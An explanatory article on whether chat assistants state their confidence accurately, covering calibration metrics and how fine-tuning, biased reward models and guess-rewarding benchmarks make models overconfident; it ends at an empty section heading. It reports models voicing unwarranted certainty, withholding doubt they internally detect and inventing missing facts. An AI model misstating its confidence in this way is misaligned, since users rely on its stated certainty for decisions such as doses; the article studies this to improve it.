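# Can chat assistants state their confidence accurately? The technical readiness of verbalized confidence

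## What does it mean for a chatbot's stated confidence to be right?

Verbalized confidence is the confidence that a language model states in its output, as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("probably"). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fluently whether or not they have the facts, so a wrong answer usually reads like a right one. When someone asks an assistant about a drug dose or a tenancy law, the stated confidence is their best clue to whether the answer is correct, unless they check it elsewhere. The clue helps only if it is accurate, and this accuracy is usually called calibration. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated assistant gives with 80% confidence are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950.

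People disagree about whether to press developers for calibrated assistants now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want developers to report calibration immediately wherever today's measures work, while research on open-ended answers continues. Others think this demand is premature because getting assistants to express uncertainty reliably in open-ended chat is still a research problem.

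### How an assistant comes to signal doubt

Every chat assistant starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model continues text rather than answering questions. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model may well follow a quiz question with another one, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

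Fine-tuning turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations, which pair instructions with good responses. They then train it on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, describes a variant called direct preference optimization, which takes less compute because it skips the second model. Many developers add more reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on demonstrations, then with preference optimization, and then on program-checked tasks. Fine-tuning makes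 assistants helpful but also tends to make them overconfident.

The finished assistant can signal doubt with a number, a hedge or an abstention. It mostly gives numbers when asked for them. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 on each multiple-choice question. A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "it is likely that". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, point out that hedges suit ordinary conversation and take almost no extra computation. But a hedge has no fixed value, and readers differ over how likely "probably" is. Abstention means declining to answer, typically with "I don't know". It is the bluntest signal because it avoids the risk of a wrong answer by giving no answer at all.

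A model can express different levels of confidence in numbers, in words and in its choice to answer, so a good result for one of these signals does not establish that the others are accurate. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the three in five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They asked each model for a whole number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and two points off for a wrong one. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Even when a model had stated 90 or more, it passed on the question 26.8% of the time. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant,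 so the figures may not apply to commercial assistants.

### Calibration and its measures

Measuring calibration takes two inputs for each answer $i$: the stated confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that for every level of confidence $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

This is a property of many answers taken together. A single answer at 70% that turns out wrong proves nothing.

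The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends on how the answers are binned. When Ghosh and colleagues went from fifteen bins to ten, the ECE of one signal dropped from 0.037 to 0.033 on the same data. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so many researchers also report the difference between average confidence and accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found that their stated confidence averaged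 88% while their accuracy was 79%, which made them overconfident by nine points.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and bold errors cost the most: a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum, a wrong answer at 60% only 0.36. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The proof takes one line. If the real chance of being right is $q$, then stating $p$ has the expected score

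$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and since the last term does not depend on $p$, the minimum lies at $p = q$. Exaggeration does not pay, and neither does false modesty. A useful benchmark is blind guessing on four-option questions: a model that guesses and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875, so a model that does worse on such questions would have done better to guess and admit it.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure has the forbidding name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a simple bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win:

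$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $p^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is a coin flip. Only the order of the confidences counts, so a model could add five points to every number it states and keep the same AUROC.

### One hundred answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It states 90% on 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It states 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The gap is 0.10 in the larger group and nothing in the smaller one, so

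$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06.$$

For the Brier score, each of the 48 right answers at 90% contributes 0.01, and each of the 12 wrong ones contributes 0.81. At 60%, each of the 24 right answers contributes 0.16, and each of the 16 wrong ones contributes 0.36. The total is 19.8, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.198.

Now take a second assistant that gives the same 100 answers, 72 of them right, and states 72% every time.

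| | Assistant that varies its confidence | Assistant that always states 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The second assistant has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The first is overconfident in its upper group, but its confidence is still informative, because its answers at 60% are wrong twice as often as its answers at 90%. The Brier score correctly ranks the first assistant ahead, but only by a small margin. Most of each score is $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.2016$, which comes from not knowing which 28 answers are wrong. Miscalibration adds 0.006 to the first assistant's score, and its ability to tell the groups apart, which statisticians call resolution, subtracts 0.0096.

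The first assistant's fault is also easier for a developer to repair. If it stated 80% wherever it now states 90%, its ECE would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.192. A developer could find that correction from a sample of marked answers. No such correction would help the second assistant, because it states the same confidence for every answer.

Real models come close to the constant case. On 842 factual and mathematical questions, Ghosh and colleagues converted models' verbal confidence labels into probabilities and compared them with sampling consistency, which is how often a model gives compatible answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The verbal labels had a better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) but half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). They looked well calibrated because they stayed near the models' average accuracy, which was 28% on these questions.

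If an assistant uses its confidence to decide when to abstain, weak discrimination makes it withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

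### Factual and faithful calibration

The standard so far has been factual calibration, which means that answers are right as often as the stated confidence implies. Faithful calibration instead compares stated confidence with the model's intrinsic confidence, its own degree of certainty, whether or not the answer is correct.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave the idea a formula. They split a response $R$ into its separate assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$. For each assertion they estimate its decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone, and the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Then

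$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\text{decisiveness}(A_j) - \text{confidence}(A_j)\,\bigr|.$$

One of their examples is a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then says he was born in 1961, hedging the date with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose the model's confidence is 1 in the first claim and 0.6 in the second, and a reader takes the hedges to mean about 0.6. The reply then scores 1. Without the hedges, the second claim has a gap of 0.4, so the average gap is 0.2 and the score falls to 0.8. Needless hedging lowers the score in the same way.

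The two standards give opposite results when a model is consistently sure of a falsehood. An assistant might name Sydney as the capital of Australia every time anyone asks, and state that it is certain. It is perfectly faithful, since it states certainty and its answers never vary. But its factual calibration is the worst possible, because the answer adds a full 1 to the sum in the Brier score. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can remove them.

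A model can be certain of a wrong answer to a question that it reliably answers correctly in another setting. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model reliably answered correctly and asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. It measured certainty from token probabilities and from repeated sampling. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting wrong answers had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and the settings were chosen to provoke errors, so the range is weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

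Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern, an uncertain answer stated without hedging, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Faithful calibration would have helped a great deal here, because the inconsistent dates reflected uncertainty that the model could have reported.

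Factual calibration is what matters to the public, because a patient who takes the wrong dose is no better off if the chatbot's stated confidence matched its internal confidence. Faithful calibration may be easier to achieve, since everything it requires is already inside the model, and it would catch errors like the one in the birthday example. But improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that leading methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make faithful calibration worse.

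### Estimating intrinsic confidence

Nobody can look up a model's intrinsic confidence. Researchers estimate it by three routes, and each estimate rests on an assumption that may fail.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. But this is the probability of one exact string of words, so "1961" and "August 1961" have separate probabilities even though their meanings are compatible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use token probabilities in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, but do not treat them as the true measure of a model's uncertainty because they are often miscalibrated. Developers of closed models often do not release token probabilities.

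A second method is to train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the model will answer correctly or consistently. But the probe may pick up something simpler than confidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. In nine of eleven factual test sets, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the signal first appeared.

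Much of the research relies on sampling consistency because it requires no access to the model's internals. Liu and colleagues draw 20 further responses to the same question and have another model judge whether each one supports the original claim. If 15 do and 5 contradict it, the estimate is 0.75. This method assumes that the spread of a model's answers under random sampling equals its degrees of belief. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) test that assumption in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, using questions that take two steps to answer. Supplying the answer to the first step can only make the question easier, yet in 31% of cases the reasoning model they tested then showed less agreement among its samples. Either the model's beliefs are incoherent or sampling fails to reveal them, and the experiment does not show which. Samples can also agree on a false answer.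 Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that common methods for detecting false answers actually detect inconsistency.

The routes can also give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three estimators to the step-by-step reasoning of the model QwQ-32B on a set of expert-level questions. Average confidence was 0.82 for a method that uses internal activations, 0.61 for token probabilities and 0.70 for sampling. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Part of the spread comes from arbitrary scaling (the token method divides a raw score by eight and caps it at 1), so a judgment of faithfulness based on these estimates is partly arbitrary too. Across 30 open models, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token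 probabilities on individual questions. The stated confidence, the estimate from token probabilities, or both could be wrong.

### Five tests of readiness

A mass-market assistant gets questions on any subject, and most of its users have no training in statistics. Five things must be true for verbalized confidence to be ready for that setting.

1. Stated confidence matches accuracy on the questions people ask. Calibration belongs to a model together with a set of questions, and Matta and colleagues show that a model with no calibration error on a whole benchmark can be badly off on parts of it. Most benchmarks use short questions with one correct answer. For open-ended requests, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concede, researchers have yet to agree on how to define either the confidence or the correctness of a response.

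2. Stated confidence distinguishes one answer from another. The assistant that always states 72% fails here, and so does one that attaches the same polite caution to every reply.

3. It survives long answers and conversation. A page of medical advice may contain thirty claims, some solid and some doubtful, and a single figure for the page would not show which are which. In conversation, confidence should move when the user brings new evidence and stay put when the user merely insists.

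4. Users understand it. A well-founded "probably" does no good if readers take it for a yes, or if they pay attention only to how fluent the answer is. This calls for experiments on people, since no score computed from the model's output can settle it.

5. It is affordable and does not make answers worse. Sampling consistency multiplies the computing cost, because, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it takes several full responses to every question. Cheaper methods may exact their price in quality, through lower accuracy, correct answers withheld, or so many qualifications that people stop reading them.

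## Why does fine-tuning make models overconfident?

The probabilities that a base model assigns to possible answers are often well calibrated, but the assistant fine-tuned from it is usually overconfident, so the problem arises during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consists of several kinds of training in sequence, and some harm calibration much more than others.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

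Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed each model questions with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. In the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, even on questions written to invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved when the prompt included solved examples, but it got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

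Good calibration is a natural result of how base models learn. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which charges the model $-\log p$ when the token that actually comes next is one to which it gave probability $p$. Suppose an answer follows a question in a share $q$ of cases. Giving it probability $p$ has the expected loss

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about whole responses. If a model's likelier responses were too probable as a group, scaling them all down would reduce the loss, so a well-trained base model should not have this fault.

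Kalai and colleagues also show that even a calibrated base model must make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after fine-tuning. Two graphs plot GPT-4's confidence in each answer option against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the fine-tuned model was significantly worse. The graphs cover only the start and end of fine-tuning, so they can't show which stage made calibration worse.

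These studies measured token probabilities, which users of a chat assistant do not see. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked whether the confidence that fine-tuned models state in words is more accurate than their token probabilities. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, school science and common misconceptions. They estimated token probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how often the model gave the same answer.

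Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence estimated from samples. For GPT-4, the ECE on trivia was 0.078 for the sampled estimate and 0.024 for the stated number. On the misconceptions, the figures were 0.445 and 0.350, so even the stated number was far off. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the stated number's ECE on the misconceptions to 0.198, perhaps because considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, as it does in people. However, Claude 1's stated numbers were slightly worse calibrated than its sampled estimates on two of the three question sets, and the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

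### Six models with and without fine-tuning

The most detailed recent comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), tests whether the overconfidence comes from the training itself or from the chat format. Assistants receive every conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested fine-tuned models only inside this template, so nobody could tell the two effects apart.

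The researchers tested six open-weight models on MMLU questions, each in three forms: the base model, the instruction-tuned model without the template, and the instruction-tuned model with it. They measured the ECE of the probabilities that each model gave to the four options.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
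| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Training and the template each made calibration worse in all six models. Training raised the average ECE by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy improved, rising by 3.7 percentage points with training and another 1.1 with the template. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B ended up with an ECE nearly seven times that of its base model, while Llama 3.1 70B's roughly doubled. In each family, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated than the larger one. The instruction-tuned models are the finished versions that developers released, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from demonstrations from that of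 learning from preferences.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked for confidence explicitly. They showed the model a question with one of its four options as the answer, asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and repeated this for the other three options. Base models were again better calibrated. When the models gave a percentage, the average ECE was 0.393 for base models and 0.608 for instruction-tuned models in the chat template. When they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the averages were 0.340 and 0.501.

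These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that stated confidence recovers some of the calibration lost in fine-tuning. Part of the conflict comes from a difference in what was compared. Tian and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model's stated confidence with the same model's token probabilities, and they did not ask base models to state their confidence. A fine-tuned model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities and still worse calibrated than a base model's stated confidence.

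But within the fine-tuned models of 2026, stated percentages also did far worse than option probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.608 against 0.220. Much of this gap comes from scoring all four options, whereas Tian and colleagues scored only the answer that the model gave. A model that gets 80% of questions right and states 80% for any answer it is shown would have an ECE of zero on its own answers, but 0.55 on all four options, because only a quarter of those are right. Option probabilities can't fail in this way because they can't add up to more than 100%. When the options appeared as the assistant's answers, the stated confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

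Scoring all four options therefore makes the assistant look worse than it would to someone who asks a question and reads the confidence in the reply. But it fairly tests what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether it is right.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

In the same experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found what they call an "ownership bias". They placed an identical answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Models stated percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own, and with verbal labels the difference was 27 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

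The effect also appears in a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which stated confidence 11 percentage points higher for answers in its own turn. The six open models showed the bias beyond multiple choice too, on school mathematics and on MMLU questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it was confident, because otherwise it would not have given that answer. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test what causes the bias.

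The bias suggests a simple fix. After the assistant answers, the developer can open a fresh exchange, present the answer as the user's, and ask how likely it is to be right. In the six models, this cut the average ECE from 0.608 to 0.429 for stated percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for verbal labels, the latter being lower than the base models' ECE. Three-quarters of the scored answers were wrong, so some of this improvement would come from anything that lowered confidence across the board. But the ECE also fell by an average of 0.148 on the questions without listed options and by 0.080 on school mathematics. The fix requires a second call to the model and doesn't remove the overconfidence that training introduced.

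### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In RLHF, the assistant learns to give answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, the assistant will learn to sound confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models have this bias.

Researchers took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. They made two copies of every answer and added a line stating a confidence score to each, chosen at random from 7 to 10 out of 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so a sensible reward model would favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, favored high confidence on 97%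 of the good answers and also on 87% of the bad ones.

The preference for high confidence could outweigh answer quality. When neither answer had a confidence line, ArmoRM picked the bad answer in 8% of pairs. When the bad answer stated high confidence and the good one stated low confidence, it picked the bad answer in 59%. A second model, trained with direct preference optimization, had a weaker bias and favored high confidence on 59% of the bad answers.

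Ordinary wording can have a similar effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the scores that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave to different phrasings. Plain statements averaged 4.0, statements with an emphatic phrase 0.8, and hedged statements −1.9. This reward model therefore favored statements that left confidence out altogether, even over emphatic ones. In conversation, leaving confidence out has much the same result as sounding certain, since the reader sees no sign of doubt.

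The usual way of training a reward model leaves room for this bias. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the model $R$ learns by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The formula asks only that the preferred answer score higher. The training pairs rarely contain stated confidence, so nothing teaches the reward model that high confidence is good on a right answer and bad on a wrong one.

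Leng and colleagues propose two repairs to the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on answers with a high confidence $h$ or a low confidence $l$ attached:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr).$$

The reward model now has to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C, the other repair, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent ones. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

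$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 if the stated confidence is 0.9, but only 2.4 if it is 0.2. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.2. Higher stated confidence now increases the reward only for answers that score above the average.

Both repairs improved calibration. On commonsense questions that Llama 3 8B answered directly, the ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Scores for general conversation were close to those of ordinary PPO. But AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.70 across all the test sets, so the models still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. The formula for PPO-C suggests one reason. Its reward is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state full confidence when an answer is likely to beat the average and zero confidence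 otherwise. This trains the model when to raise or lower its confidence, but doesn't reward it for stating 70% when the chance of being right is 70%. A related repair for direct preference optimization did improve AUROC in several tests, including from 0.53 to 0.72 for a Mistral model on school mathematics with written-out reasoning.

The evidence that ordinary PPO worsens calibration is weaker than the evidence that reward models are biased. Leng and colleagues write that PPO makes calibration worse, but their own results for Llama 3 8B show a lower ECE after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the ECE rose in eight of twelve, always by less than 0.02. Higher accuracy explains some of the drop in Llama's ECE. On school mathematics with written-out reasoning, Llama 3 8B went from 55% to 74% correct while its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost 1 both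 before and after PPO, as they would for a model that states near-certainty every time. The model's stated confidence therefore stayed about as high as before, and its ECE fell because more of its answers were correct.

### Probability that piles up on one answer

Reinforcement learning can damage token probabilities even if the reward model has no taste for confidence. Suppose one answer to a question has an 80% chance of being right and the only alternative has 20%. A right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives the first answer with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

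$$0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.2+0.6\pi.$$

The expected reward is highest at $\pi=1$, so training on reward pushes the model to give the likelier answer every time. Cross-entropy training would have settled at $\pi=0.8$, but after training on reward, the model's probability no longer reflects the 20% risk that the answer is wrong. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which keeps $\pi$ from reaching 1.

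Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarize it, training for human preference concentrates probability on the favored answer and away from others that may be correct. This inflates confidence measured from token probabilities. It also inflates confidence measured from sampling consistency, because the model repeatedly gives the same answer.

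If the collapse is only partial, a developer can reverse much of it. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities. At 2.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/2.5 and the results are rescaled to add up to 1, so an overconfident split of 97% to 3% becomes roughly 80% to 20%. This works because training had exaggerated the differences between answers without destroying the information in them. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment can repair.

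The bias of reward models explains verbalized overconfidence more directly than collapse does, because a model could give the same answer every time and still write "60% sure" after it.

### Marking that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues point to the tests developers use to judge their models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

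A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. The 10% guess now has an expected score of −2.6. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, so a threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

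Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state such a threshold in each question's instructions. They argue that a separate test for false answers would not be enough, because developers would still optimize for the many tests that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also makes the test fair, because a model can then use the penalty to determine when to answer. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and one that guesses more often may each be right for some users.

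Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not train a model under each marking scheme to compare the results. Their argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated numbers, since a test that ignores stated confidence gives a model no reason to write 95% instead of 40%. But it applies directly to reinforcement learning on tasks checked by a program, where the marks are used to train the model. When the program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else, abstaining earns nothing during training, just as it earns nothing on the tests.

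### Does training for reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and many learn to do this through rewards based on a program's check of their answers. The extra reasoning makes them better at detecting gaps in their knowledge on some questions, but less likely to acknowledge them on others.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned in different ways from the same base model. One had ordinary instruction tuning. A second learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, and a third had that same training followed by reinforcement learning. The table covers their models with 32 billion parameters.

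| Training | ECE on graduate-level science | ECE on short factual questions | Factual questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.411 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| Imitation of reasoning | 0.217 | 0.702 | 76 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.174 | 0.624 | 63 |

The last column also counts a second set of factual questions. On science questions, the reasoning models were much better calibrated, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.60 to about 0.79. Part of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy, which rose from 39% to 63%. On factual questions, where long reasoning helps little, imitation made calibration worse and reinforcement learning only returned it to its earlier level.

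The 32-billion-parameter model that imitated reasoning abstained much less than the instruction-tuned model. On the questions that it answered and the instruction-tuned model declined, it was right only 3.7% of the time. Its ECE on those questions was 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of around 75%. Greater size seems to help, though. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, had a better ECE on short factual questions than its instruction-tuned relative DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515), although it too abstained much less.

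Zeng and colleagues' small reasoning models started from the base model, not the instruction-tuned one, so they may never have learned to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests two reasoning models against the models they were made from. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. After training for reasoning, the models abstained 24% less on average. They often made up the missing information, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most.

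Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model, Tülu 3, through each stage of its fine-tuning. Training on demonstrations and then on preferences mostly made the model better at abstaining, except on questions with missing information. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks checked by a program, made it worse at abstaining. This fits the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe, since that stage rewards only correct results.

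Models often express doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the written steps than in the final responses, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped models do so without causing many needless refusals, so they had not lost the ability altogether.

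These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for today's assistants. Results also varied between developers. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison by OpenAI in which its reasoning model o1 was better calibrated on factual questions than GPT-4o and declined to answer more of them. Training for reasoning evidently doesn't have to reduce abstention.

### Is the damage inherent in fine-tuning?

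Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule that training on demonstrations still uses and preference optimization does not. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested several models that take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved more often than it got worse.

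However, Zeng and colleagues' small models became worse calibrated on facts after learning from a stronger model's demonstrations. Cross-entropy training teaches a model how likely the demonstrator is to write something, not how likely the model itself is to be right. A demonstrator that knows the answer states it without hedging, and a model that lacks that knowledge can still learn to answer the same way.

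On balance, fine-tuning makes models overconfident because of what developers reward and demonstrate. Leng and colleagues changed only how the reward treated confidence, keeping the models and the kind of training the same, and got better calibration with little loss in quality. That would be hard to explain if fine-tuning inherently harmed calibration. Calibration did worsen in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, but each had gone through its developer's usual training, so the comparison doesn't show that the harm is unavoidable.

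Preserving the base model's calibration during fine-tuning would not be enough to make verbalized confidence accurate. The base models in that comparison averaged an ECE of 0.062 for their option probabilities but 0.393 for the percentages they stated. The harsh scoring may account for some of that gap, but pretraining still seems to give a model good probabilities without teaching it to report them. A developer who wants accurate stated confidence has to train for it, for example with a reward based on a proper scoring rule.

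## How accurate is the confidence that current assistants state?

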